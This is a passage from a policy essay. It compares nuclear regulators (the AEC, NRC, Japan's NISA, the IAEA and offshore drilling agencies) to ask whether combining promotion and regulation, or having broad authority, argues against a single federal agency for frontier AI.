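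In July, the NRC published a radiation proposal that would remove the AEC's "as low as practicable" principle, which later became "as low as reasonably achievable". The NRC would instead use fixed dose thresholds to decide how much control is necessary. This would address the utilities' old complaint about vagueness, but a company already below a threshold would have less reason to reduce exposure further.

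In a letter published in September by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, both Democrats, asked how the NRC had judged the combined effect of these changes and what results would make it restore a rule it had removed. They counted 27 rulemakings covering 47 regulations, as well as 71 guidance documents. Each change might be reasonable on its own, but an agency that alters so many rules at once, after losing many of its senior experts, will struggle to tell which change caused a later problem.

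### Reactors approved by the Department of Energy

The Department of Energy promotes nuclear power, as ERDA did before it, and it has always judged the safety of its own research reactors. In 2025 it began using this authority to approve test reactors that private companies designed. It selected eleven projects that August for a Reactor Pilot Program. Trump asked for three advanced reactors to reach criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026.

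Antares Nuclear, Valar Atomics and Deployable Energy each brought a reactor to criticality in June. Aalo Atomics followed at Idaho National Laboratory in early July, about eight months after breaking ground. Aalo ran a zero-power test, in which the reactor produces almost no heat. Such a test can show that the fuel behaves as its designers calculated. It leaves very little decay heat to remove, so the hazard is small, but it doesn't test the cooling that worried engineers in the 1970s. World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026) reports that by August another company, Oklo, had reached criticality with a test reactor near Lockhart, Texas.

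The Department of Energy (2026) called Aalo's result "yet another win for the American nuclear energy renaissance". The department had chosen these reactors for support, had a presidential deadline for starting them, and decided whether they were safe enough to start. The AEC was in a similar position over the Detroit reactor in 1956. No evidence has emerged that the department ignored a known danger, but it had the same reasons as the AEC to be optimistic.

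Selling electricity to the public still requires an NRC licence. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies use analyses and test data from earlier reactor projects in a commercial application if the Department of Energy or the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, has already authorised the design. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still meet all of the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

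Reusing good test data is sensible, and the ACRS asked for more test data in the Detroit case. The risk is that the NRC will accept the promoter's judgment along with its data. In September 2025 David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told senators about a meeting at which Seth Cohen, a Department of Energy lawyer, had said the NRC would "sort of rubber-stamp" reactors the two departments had approved. Wright had objected. Another person familiar with the meeting told Camacho that Cohen had only proposed that the agencies review reactors at the same time. But ProPublica found records of a different meeting, in Idaho, at which Cohen told people to assume that the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do".

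The department also had influence inside the agency. Cohen sat on a committee that steered the NRC's reforms. Three people with knowledge of a mid-2025 White House meeting told Camacho that a Trump aide had made clear there that Energy Secretary Chris Wright was in charge. Most of this account comes from anonymous sources, and two department officials said that the administration's representative at the NRC had never told commissioners how to vote on a particular matter. In January 2026, Wright dropped his department's version of the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle. He wrote that this was meant to advance the department's discussions with the NRC, which proposed a similar change six months later.

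Stephen Burns, a former NRC chairman, thought it was good for NRC staff to observe the department's reviews. He said the real test would come when the NRC had to judge designs the department had already approved.

### The president's power to dismiss

Congress gave NRC commissioners the same protection from dismissal as AEC commissioners, so the president could remove one only for a reason such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court had upheld such a limit for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates business practices, in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). Trump gave no such reason when he fired two FTC commissioners in March 2025, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

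On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the officials who exercise it. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, so its members exercise executive power. In a separate case that day, the Court let the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, keep their protection from removal because of the Fed's distinct history.

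The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the ruling covers only the FTC, but similar protections at other agencies are now on "precarious legal footing". The NRC writes rules, grants licences and fines companies, so an exception for it would be hard to defend. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the dissenting justices named the NRC among the agencies whose heads the president could now dismiss without cause.

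Jud Mathews, a law professor at Penn State, argued in *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the NRC is no longer independent and that accidents are now more likely unless others compensate. He hoped companies would do more of their own risk analysis and expected insurers to raise premiums for those that did not. His prediction about accidents is plausible, since a commissioner who expects to be fired for refusing a licence has less reason to refuse it. But nobody can yet measure the effect, and Trump had put much the same pressure on the agency a year before the ruling.

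Others think the loss is smaller. Stein argued in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that the NRC was never wholly independent and that this need not be a problem. Nieh made a similar point in June 2026, shortly before the ruling. Acharya (2026) reported in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* that Nieh agreed with the administration about faster licensing but denied that this compromised safety. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026) summarised a roundtable held that February, where participants worried that the public might stop trusting the regulator and then stop supporting nuclear power.

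The AEC's history suggests that protecting regulators from dismissal and separating them from the promotion of reactors solve different problems. The AEC's commissioners were protected from dismissal, but they still approved the Detroit reactor partly for the sake of their own programme. *Slaughter* removed that protection but left the NRC with its own staff, budget and research office, and no duty to develop reactors. A president who wants reactors built quickly can now dismiss both the Energy Secretary and the commissioners who are supposed to check the department's designs. Presidential pressure can therefore bring back the conflict between promoting and regulating reactors that Congress removed in 1974 by splitting the AEC.

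The president's orders must still comply with the law. The NRC must find that a plant gives the public adequate protection, and opponents can ask a court to overturn a licence that fails this test. Since 2024, courts have also had to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. This helps opponents most in disputes about a law's wording. Judges are much less likely to overrule engineers about whether a reactor core will stay cool, as the Supreme Court showed in the Detroit case.

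Congress could also make the NRC harder for a president to control without limiting dismissals. The Congressional Research Service suggests rules on how many members must be present or agree before an agency acts. The NRC already needs three commissioners to act, but all three may belong to the same party, so a president could dismiss the other two and the agency could still issue licences. Requiring four votes would mean every licence needed the support of at least one commissioner from outside the largest party, but it could also leave the NRC unable to decide anything when seats were empty.

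## Weapons plants, other countries and other regulators compared

The NRC's record alone cannot show how much Congress achieved by separating regulation from promotion, because electricity demand, interest rates and the safety rules all changed in the same years. Comparing it with agencies that kept both jobs helps. In 1974 Congress continued to combine the two at the weapons plants, letting ERDA, later part of the Department of Energy, both run the plants and judge their safety. Japan kept its nuclear regulator inside its industry ministry until 2012, and some agencies outside nuclear power have also served the industries they regulated.

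### Weapons plants that regulated themselves

To get plutonium for bombs, the AEC's contractors dissolved used reactor fuel in acid, which left a highly radioactive liquid. At Hanford they stored it in underground tanks, eventually 177 of them, most with a single steel wall. In 1973 one tank leaked about 115,000 gallons over roughly seven weeks before the operators noticed.

The Fernald plant near Cincinnati made uranium metal for the weapons programme. Officials found uranium in wells outside the plant in 1981, but the wells' users did not learn of it for about three years. In 1984 the Department of Energy also disclosed that the plant's dust collectors had released nearly 300 pounds of enriched uranium oxide. The department paid $78 million in 1989 to settle a lawsuit by residents. That June the FBI searched the Rocky Flats plant near Denver for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell,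 the contractor that made plutonium bomb cores there, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid $18.5 million.

Until 1984 the Department of Energy maintained that the main federal law on hazardous waste, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, did not apply to its weapons plants. It cited the act's exception for activities covered by the Atomic Energy Act and argued that complying might force it to reveal secrets. In May 1983 the department admitted that the Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had lost about two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977, and environmental groups sued it.

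The plaintiffs won in April 1984. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Legal Envtl. Assistance Found. v. Hodel* (1984), the judge held that the waste law applied to Y-12 wherever it was consistent with the Atomic Energy Act, and found that the plant was discharging pollutants into water without a permit. The Department of Energy might still escape particular requirements. In an opinion written while the case was pending, Department of Justice lawyers gave the example of a rule that would force the Department of Energy to disclose Restricted Data or prevent it from doing work that Congress had authorised.

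State and federal environmental officials could now apply the waste law to the plants. In *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy* (1991), a Colorado court held that the department had violated the law by storing waste at Rocky Flats without a permit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1992, in a case Ohio had brought over Fernald, that states could not fine the department for past violations. Congress amended the law later that year to allow such fines.

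The department kept control of purely radioactive material, however. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use the federal water pollution law to regulate radioactive materials covered by the Atomic Energy Act. Outsiders therefore gained their authority over the weapons plants through mercury, acids and solvents, which an ordinary factory might also spill. Other agencies had similarly gained a say over civilian reactors because power stations released heat into rivers.

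In 1988 Congress also created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee nuclear safety at the weapons sites. The president appoints its five members, who can investigate a site and send recommendations to the Secretary of Energy. The secretary must respond publicly but may reject the recommendations. The board cannot fine anyone or close a plant, so it is more like the AEC's old advisory committee on reactors than like the NRC.

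Even this limited check depends on the president filling the seats. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reports that the board was down to one member after its acting chairman's term ended in October 2025. The Spokesman-Review reported the same month that the board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations by January 2026 unless it got new members.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, puts the cost of the remaining clean-up at more than half a trillion dollars in *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026). The department has finished with 92 of 107 sites, but the 15 that remain include Hanford. An earlier GAO report of the same name found that the estimated cost of the most expensive continuing activities, such as treating soil, had risen by about $75 billion since 2022.

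Outside regulation also has drawbacks. Experts told GAO that the department had passed over a cheaper and technically sound treatment for one type of waste in Idaho because of an existing agreement with its regulators. The department instead spent years on another method, which it eventually judged worse and suspended.

### How much the weapons plants prove

Weapons production left a larger mess than civilian nuclear power, but the difference is only limited evidence of what an outside regulator achieves. One agency ran both civilian licensing and weapons production until 1975, when only the civilian side got an outside regulator. Much of the contamination is older than that split. Some of it is older than the AEC, because the army's engineers built Hanford's first waste tanks during the war and meant to find a permanent solution later. The arms race then kept production urgent for decades.

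Secrecy also mattered, because neighbours could not complain about releases they had never heard of, and an outside regulator would have had to work under the same classification rules. The chemistry differed too, since a power station keeps its fuel sealed in metal tubes while a plutonium plant dissolves it. A private company dissolved fuel at West Valley, New York, from 1966 to 1972 under an AEC licence and left about 600,000 gallons of highly radioactive waste. Taxpayers have paid for most of the clean-up. The AEC supplied more than half of the fuel, mainly from a reactor at Hanford, and commercial power stations supplied less.

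The navy's reactors are hard to reconcile with the view that self-regulation alone causes safety failures. The programme that Hyman Rickover founded designs these reactors, oversees how crews run them and judges their safety, without NRC licences. It reports no reactor accident in about seventy years. It has asked the NRC for advice on new designs but makes the decisions itself. Rickover's programme had strict training, a narrow task and a customer whose crews would live next to the reactors.

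The weapons plants suggest that an owner that polices itself can neglect a hazard for a long time, and that outsiders with legal powers can make it disclose the hazard and start paying for repairs. The department's behaviour changed noticeably after 1984, although its mission and its contractors' work stayed the same. But the arms race was also winding down by the end of the 1980s, which made it easier to stop production and clean up. The case offers little evidence about promoting an industry, because the department did not have to win customers for a weapons industry.

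### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan is a better match for the AEC's conflict between promoting and regulating civilian reactors. From 2001 its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated power stations as part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station and knocked out the power for its cooling systems. Decay heat then melted three reactor cores.

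Parliament appointed an inquiry under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan. In July 2012 the inquiry called the accident "manmade" and found that NISA and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off all power and damage the core. NISA also knew that the company had not dealt with the danger, but did not order it to act. The inquiry blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company, and criticised NISA's lack of independence from the officials who promoted nuclear power. A separate government inquiry under Yotaro Hatamura, an engineer, also called for an independent regulator.

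Both inquiries had access to people and documents, so their findings are stronger evidence than the timing of the accident alone. Even so, they described several faults at once. NISA showed signs of capture, since it depended on the utilities for technical knowledge and its officials could expect industry jobs when they retired.

Japan also had an advisory safety body with no promotional duties, the Nuclear Safety Commission, which was in the prime minister's Cabinet Office, outside the industry ministry. In the early 1990s the commission considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of electrical power, and asked the utilities to help explain why they need not. Its separation from the ministry evidently did not make it sceptical enough.

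The Onagawa power station had the same regulators as Fukushima Daiichi but survived the tsunami. It was nearer the earthquake, but its owner, Tohoku Electric, had chosen to build almost fifteen metres above the sea, while Fukushima Daiichi's reactors stood at about ten metres. The difference began with Tokyo Electric's decision to build lower, though a stricter regulator could have made up for it.

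*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012), a dissertation on regulators with several jobs, recounts that Prime Minister Naoto Kan called for separating nuclear regulation from promotion soon after the Fukushima accident. By August 2011 the government planned to merge NISA, the nuclear regulator, with the Nuclear Safety Commission under the Environment Ministry. Parliament gave the new regulator more independence than the government had planned. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012, is attached to that ministry, but its five commissioners decide independently. The law also restricts its staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power.

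The new authority has been much tougher. It required every reactor to meet new rules on earthquakes, tsunamis and loss of power before restarting. In November 2024 it formally refused a restart for the first time, for the second reactor at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. Separation probably helped, but a regulator founded in the year after Fukushima would have been under pressure to be strict wherever the government had put it. The Kurokawa inquiry warned that changing the names of institutions would not be enough.

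### "Effective separation" as an international rule

Japan had already accepted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments adopted in 1994 after the Chernobyl disaster. It requires each member to ensure an "effective separation" between its regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The convention covers only civilian power stations on land, so it does not apply to the American weapons plants.

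The rule concerns functions and does not require the regulator to be in a different ministry. In 2007 a team of foreign experts, sent by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at Japan's request, judged the country's nuclear regulator, NISA, effectively independent of the part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and suggested making this clearer in law. The convention relies on members reviewing one another's reports and has no penalties. The convention is good evidence that nuclear officials in many countries came to think separation wise, but poor evidence that separation works, because a country could satisfy its reviewers with an arrangement like Japan's.

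### The agency that still promotes and inspects

The IAEA has combined promotion and inspection since 1957. Its statute requires it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not serve a military purpose. Some of its staff help countries use nuclear technology for medicine, farming and electricity. Its inspectors count nuclear material, check seals and review camera footage to keep governments from secretly diverting uranium or plutonium to a bomb.

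A double role does not always ruin an inspector's credibility, and the IAEA has sometimes been independent when this was difficult. In March 2003 it told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, although the United States, its largest contributor, was about to invade partly on the claim that one existed. In 2006 the IAEA's governing board reported Iran to the Security Council, although the agency had helped Iran with civilian projects.

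Combining promotion with oversight is more useful for the IAEA than it was for the AEC, because the IAEA can inspect a country only with that country's agreement, whereas the AEC could refuse a licence to any American company. Many poorer countries agreed to inspections partly because they expected help with civilian technology in return, so an inspectorate that offered nothing might have had fewer places to inspect. The IAEA's two jobs also conflict less directly than the AEC's did, since a government can run a successful power station without diverting plutonium.

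The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) both promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects for weapons use, and these missions conflict over who gets help. Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, ask what the agency's double mission can teach people designing institutions for AI, and they cite two studies of this problem. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar link in 2014 for some of the IAEA's own technical help. Governments that already want a bomb may seek out such help, so the link doesn't prove that the help caused the weapons programmes, but it does suggest that promotion can add to the inspectors' work.

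The IAEA's best-known failure was missing a secret weapons programme in Iraq before 1991. This happened largely because its inspectors normally visited only the sites a country had declared, rather than because the agency also promoted nuclear technology. Governments responded by giving inspectors wider access, and let the agency keep its promotional work.

Historians disagree about how deliberately the IAEA used its double role as promoter and inspector. In H-Diplo (2024), a roundtable on the agency's history, the Japan specialist Kurosaki questioned whether its leaders were really so worried about its survival. Whatever they intended, the IAEA is an exception to the rule that an inspector must not promote what it inspects. The exception applies most clearly where an inspector needs the consent of those it inspects, which national regulators do not.

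### Offshore oil, from merger to split and back

American offshore drilling shows what can go wrong with both separate and combined agencies. Before 1982, one bureau of the Interior Department sold leases to oil companies and another, the Geological Survey, supervised the drilling and collected royalties. The two argued over jurisdiction, duplicated some work and neglected other work. The Geological Survey was mainly a scientific body, and it collected royalties so badly that theft and evasion cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

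The Interior Department responded by merging these functions into the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which evaluated the seabed, sold leases, inspected rigs and collected the money. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers and started a spill of several million barrels of oil. A month later the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that he would divide the agency because its missions conflicted. By October 2011 separate bodies handled revenue, leasing and safety.

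Carrigan looked at the MMS's history and doubted that collecting oil revenue had kept the agency from policing the industry properly, as many people believed after the spill. The revenue staff worked mostly in Colorado, more than a thousand miles from the staff who dealt with the Gulf, and the two groups had trouble even exchanging production figures. Regulation and leasing were much more closely connected, with staff in shared offices, so one could have crowded out the other.

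He thought politics largely decided which one got priority. Regulation was a main subject of more than twenty congressional hearings involving the MMS in its first thirteen years, but of only one in the next fifteen. Until the mid-1990s Congress cut the leasing programme's budget much more than the regulatory programme's, but from 1996 to 2009 leasing gained almost $5 million more than regulation. In 2006 Congress also told the agency to try to lease almost six million more acres within a year. A separate safety bureau would have faced the same pressure from Congress.

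The national commission that investigated the spill blamed a series of mistakes by BP and its contractors, but also found that the regulators had lacked the powers, money and expertise to prevent them. An agency could be short of petroleum engineers even if it did not also sell leases.

In July 2026 the Interior Department undid part of the reform by reuniting leasing and safety in a Marine Minerals Administration, while leaving revenue collection separate. In its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the department argued that company failures had caused the 2010 disaster, that stricter rules on wells and safety management were now in force, and that having two bureaus meant duplicate managers and computer systems. Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that people who had investigated offshore regulation after the spill feared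 the merger would weaken oversight.

The department's first argument is partly right, though the commission blamed the regulators too. The second argument is a reason to be cautious in judging the years of separation. The government strengthened the rules around the time it divided the agency, so nobody can credit a safer record to the division alone. The merger is too recent to have produced evidence of its own.

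### Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies

Disasters are a biased sample of regulators with two jobs, because those that avoid accidents don't face hearings. Carrigan therefore compared 144 federal agencies using ratings that the White House budget office gave to 1,062 government programmes between 2002 and 2008. He used the part of each rating that scored, from 0 to 100, whether a programme had met its goals, and averaged these scores for each agency, giving more weight to larger programmes.

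| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.30 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.20 |
| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.90 |

The agencies with both kinds of work scored about 9 points below the other 106 taken together. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would appear less than 2 percent of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan accounted for each agency's funding and department. Most other combinations of work, such as research with grants, showed no clear penalty.

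But the mixed agencies did about equally badly at both jobs, averaging 49.00 for their regulatory programmes and 48.23 for their other programmes. If they had been sacrificing regulation to the other work, as critics said of the AEC and NISA, the regulatory score should have been lower. Employees of mixed agencies were also slightly less likely to say they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, but adjusting for this reduced the gap by only about 14 percent.

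These numbers don't support a strong causal claim. Carrigan compared different agencies over the same years and did not follow agencies before and after a split. Congress may give mixed duties to agencies whose work is harder anyway. The "other work" could be collecting taxes or running a service, which is very different from promoting the industry the agency regulates. Officials under a Republican president rated the agencies, and those with a conservative reputation scored noticeably higher, though Carrigan adjusted for this in some of his tests. An agency can also meet all its yearly goals and still be badly prepared for a rare disaster.

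His later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), examines a problem closer to the AEC's. Agencies with more programmes again performed worse, and the main reason seemed to be that they had to take conflicting attitudes toward the same people or companies. The AEC did this in 1957, when it signed a contract to help the owners of the Detroit reactor while deciding whether they could keep building the reactor.

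Carrigan nevertheless doubted that splitting agencies is a general solution. Jobs with conflicting goals may still depend on each other's information, and dividing them can bring back the quarrels and gaps that led to a merger. In 2012 he noted that the new offshore agencies closely resembled the arrangement that had failed before 1982, and he warned of an "oscillating cycle" of mergers and breakups, a pattern that the 2026 merger fits.

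He also built a mathematical model of when splitting an agency is worthwhile, and much depends on how outside events affect its two jobs. If the same events help or hurt both, it matters less whether one agency does them or two. If the effects are unrelated, a combined agency gains most from moving people and money where they are needed. Splitting looks best when events that help one job tend to hurt the other, because a combined agency then has the most to lose from misjudging its priorities and less to gain from coordination.

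By this reasoning, the AEC was a better candidate for division than many agencies. The rush of reactor orders in the late 1960s was a success for its promotional staff but overwhelmed its regulators. But a serious accident would have hurt both missions. The model does not show which effect was larger, and the commissioners had far more experience of new orders than of serious accidents.

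## Whether the case argues against one agency for frontier AI

People who cite the AEC as a warning against a single AI agency rely on five claims, though they rarely spell out all of them:

1. The AEC had authority over a whole technology.
2. It protected safety badly and lost the public's trust.
3. It failed because its authority was so broad.
4. A single agency for frontier AI would have the same fault.
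5. The harm would outweigh the benefits of having one agency.

The AEC had authority over almost all of nuclear technology, including bombs, reactors, nuclear fuel and the secrets of making them. Its authority did not cover radium, X-ray machines or uranium mines.

The AEC also lost the public's trust, as its own director of regulation admitted by 1971. Its safety record is harder to judge. No accident at a licensed power reactor killed a member of the public while the AEC was in charge, and the LOFT experiments later suggested that emergency cooling would have worked. The country's only fatal reactor accident killed three operators in January 1961 at SL-1, a small army reactor at the AEC's test site in Idaho. Neither SL-1 nor the weapons plants, which caused the worst contamination, needed a licence. In its civilian work, the AEC can fairly be criticised for approving reactors before it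 had good evidence about their safety and then being slow to look for it.

People disagree much more about why this happened, and about whether it would happen again with AI.

### Three readings of the AEC's history

Michael Lind, an American writer on politics and economics, thinks the AEC's authority was too broad. In *How should AI be regulated?* (The Spectator, 2025), he imagines a government in 1900 creating a Department of Electricity to write one code for everything with a battery, a motor or wiring, from houses to toys. He thinks the job would have been impossibly complicated. Governments instead put electrical rules into building codes and product safety rules. Lind considers the AEC the real equivalent of his imaginary department, and he reports that many energy analysts blame the concentration of authority in the AEC and then the NRC for slow reactor licensing. He wants existing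 regulators to cover AI in their own industries, and he criticises American governments for having given early internet companies special treatment.

The comparison with electricity is weaker than it looks. The AEC regulated reactors and radioactive materials, but it didn't license the appliances that ran on nuclear electricity. It was closer to a regulator of power stations, which electricity also had. New York and Wisconsin gave state commissions power over electricity companies in 1907, and in 1935 Congress gave a federal commission power over wholesale sales between states. These commissions mainly controlled prices, but they show that a government can regulate the production of a technology in one place and its uses in many others.

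Lind's evidence is also about slow licensing, and he does not argue that the AEC's reactors were unsafe. Anyone who combines his evidence with the usual complaint that the AEC was lax has to explain how broad authority made the same agency both too strict and too lenient. People have also complained for decades that the NRC is slow, though it never ran weapons or reactor programmes.

On a second reading, the problem was the AEC's combination of promotion and regulation. This is the usual explanation of the 1974 split, and its best evidence is the Detroit vote of 1956, when Commissioner Harold Vance weighed unanswered safety questions against the needs of the AEC's programme. Carrigan's article *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* suggests that, in agencies generally, employees who have to both support and restrain the same companies become unsure which job comes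 first, and their work suffers. If this reading is right, Congress could safely put all of frontier AI under one agency, as long as nobody in the agency had to make the industry grow.

Others, including Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, think central control worked. The two study China at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), they argue that a country facing both a powerful rival and a disruptive technology needs a "centralized, clear regulatory environment" that encourages commercial development. They credit the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 with letting American companies commercialise nuclear technology safely for generations under federal oversight.

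But the AEC lasted only about twenty years as the single regulator under that act, and the divided system that replaced it has lasted fifty. This history is better evidence for federal control than for a single agency, since the NRC and ERDA were both federal. The two ideas can be confused in debates over AI as well. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that dealt partly with chemical, biological and nuclear risks from AI. Critics objected that states should leave national security to the federal government, according to Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?*. Someone could agree with them and still want several federal agencies to share the work.

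In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj argued that AI companies should copy the nuclear industry's self-regulation, because one company's recklessness can hurt all the others. He still considers government regulation essential.

### Did breadth cause the trouble?

A fair test would compare agencies that differed in either breadth or duties, but not both. The 1974 split alone cannot provide that test, because Congress changed both at once. The new regulator was narrower because it had no weapons work, and it had one fewer duty because it did not develop reactors. Other cases separate breadth from duties a little better.

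| Agency | What it covered | Did the same body promote and regulate? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1954–1975 | Military and civilian nuclear technology | Yes | Approved the Detroit reactor with safety questions open; put off cooling tests |
| Japan's NISA, 2001–2012 | Civilian nuclear power | Yes, within one ministry | Left the tsunami danger at Fukushima uncorrected |
| Minerals Management Service, 1982–2010 | Offshore drilling and other seabed minerals | Yes | Lacked the expertise to prevent the Deepwater Horizon spill |
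| NRC, since 1975 | Civilian nuclear technology | No | Missed warnings before Three Mile Island |
| Federal Aviation Administration, since 1996 | Civil aviation | Mostly no | Missed a fatal flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX |

An agency can fail to control serious hazards without having broad authority, as NISA and the Minerals Management Service did with much narrower responsibilities than the AEC's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) covers nearly all of civil aviation, and flying on U.S. airlines became very safe under it. Congress cut back its duty to promote aviation in 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida. But the FAA later let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety checking on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Although the FAA had little responsibility for promoting aviation by then, it had come to depend on Boeing's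 experts.

At the weapons plants, the Department of Energy's behaviour improved after outsiders gained power over some of the hazards in 1984, although the department's scope stayed the same.

These cases are a poor sample because most are famous only because of a disaster. None of the agencies covered both military and civilian uses while handling only safety, so they provide no evidence of how such a regulator would have done.

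The breadth of the AEC's authority does explain some of its history, including why its weapons offices resisted stricter radiation limits for power stations in 1969 and why the unions struggled to find expert witnesses for the Detroit hearing. It also left the commissioners little time for regulation.

Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3* suggests a different cause. In its account, Congress gave the AEC a worrying amount of power and independence and cut it off from other departments. Perhaps because members saw the danger, Congress then involved itself in the agency's decisions, which blurred the line between lawmakers and administrators. This explanation fits the Joint Committee's behaviour well. It also overlaps with the breadth of the AEC's authority, because sending every nuclear question to one agency and one committee left few others in a position to object.

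Combined duties do not always cause harm. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics cited the failures of large banks as evidence that the Federal Reserve supervised banks poorly. Carrigan describes the defence that close contact with banks gave the Fed information it needed to set monetary policy and lend in an emergency. Congress let the Fed keep supervising banks. Regulating a company and learning from it can support each other, but regulating it and trying to make it grow often do not.

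The evidence suggests that the AEC made its worst civilian decisions mainly because of its mixed duties, not its broad authority. But its broad authority made some of those decisions harder for outsiders to correct.

### How AI differs from nuclear technology

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to think about governing AI. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful despite the differences between the two technologies that critics usually list, because finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI also teaches us something. Several of the works on domestic safety draw on nuclear power and other dangerous industries and call for a single outside body to oversee AI. They look to the NRC as a possible model more than to the AEC.

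OODA Loop, a technology and security website, describes a plan modeled on the AEC, in which the federal government would own AI infrastructure and private companies would operate it, as they did at the AEC's laboratories. That would be a large change, because *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two.

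Private ownership of AI changes which dangers of a single agency matter most. The AEC owned the nuclear fuel and had to persuade wary utilities to use it. AI companies are building without much persuasion, so a government has less reason to make promotion an agency's job. But an AI regulator would face a rich and confident industry from the start, which makes capture more likely than it was in 1955. It would also depend on the companies for access to their models, whereas the AEC's own laboratories had helped invent the reactors it licensed.

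AI also has far more uses than atomic energy. *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, from the Washington think tank R Street Institute, argues that an agency with power over all of them would regulate the whole economy and take over much of Congress's role. The paper accepts that gathering technical experts in one place might help. But judging AI in policing requires knowledge of policing, and the people with that knowledge already work in dozens of existing agencies.

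This is a good argument against an agency for all AI, and Lind's warning is also about AI "in all its uses". The argument is much weaker against an agency for frontier AI. In a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin complains that people confuse regulating what AI does in a country, which governments already do, with regulating the development of the most capable systems, which he thinks is much harder. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) opposes a central government regulator but thinks frontier AI is a sensible scope, partly because so few companies build it.

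What counts as frontier AI keeps changing, however. Uranium-235 is the same substance it was in 1946, so the AEC could license it under a lasting definition. A rule that covers AI models above a certain size soon covers ordinary ones, and Ball notes that many thresholds failed to capture the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to extra training after the main run. He would regulate the companies rather than the models. A similar proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that American law often treats financial and insurance companies this way because their risky products change quickly.

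The pace of AI development would also make the AEC's methods hard to apply. The AEC took almost three years to reach a final decision on the Detroit reactor's permit. Ball expects whatever an AI model can do at great expense today to cost about a tenth as much within a year, and he notes that developers adjust their models almost every week. A licence for one fixed model would soon be out of date. A regulator would need to keep monitoring a company's work, more like the inspectors at an operating power station.

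AI has no scarce raw material like uranium, but it needs expensive equipment. Klyman and Piliero compare advanced chips with nuclear material, because each is a physical input that few countries can produce. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) distinguishes the finished model from the process of making it, in answer to the objection that software is too intangible to control. If trends continue, the largest training runs of 2030 will be hard for an inspector to miss, because they will use 5 gigawatts of power, as much as five large reactors produce, and tens of millions of H100-type chips.

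Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. The comparison with nuclear material fails once a model has been trained, because anyone who obtains its weights, the numbers that make up the model, can copy them. The AEC could order a company to return its fuel, but no agency could recall a model that thousands of people had downloaded. An AI regulator would therefore have to make its important decisions before release, and perhaps during training, when it knew least about the model. The AEC, by contrast, could postpone its full safety finding until the reactor was finished.

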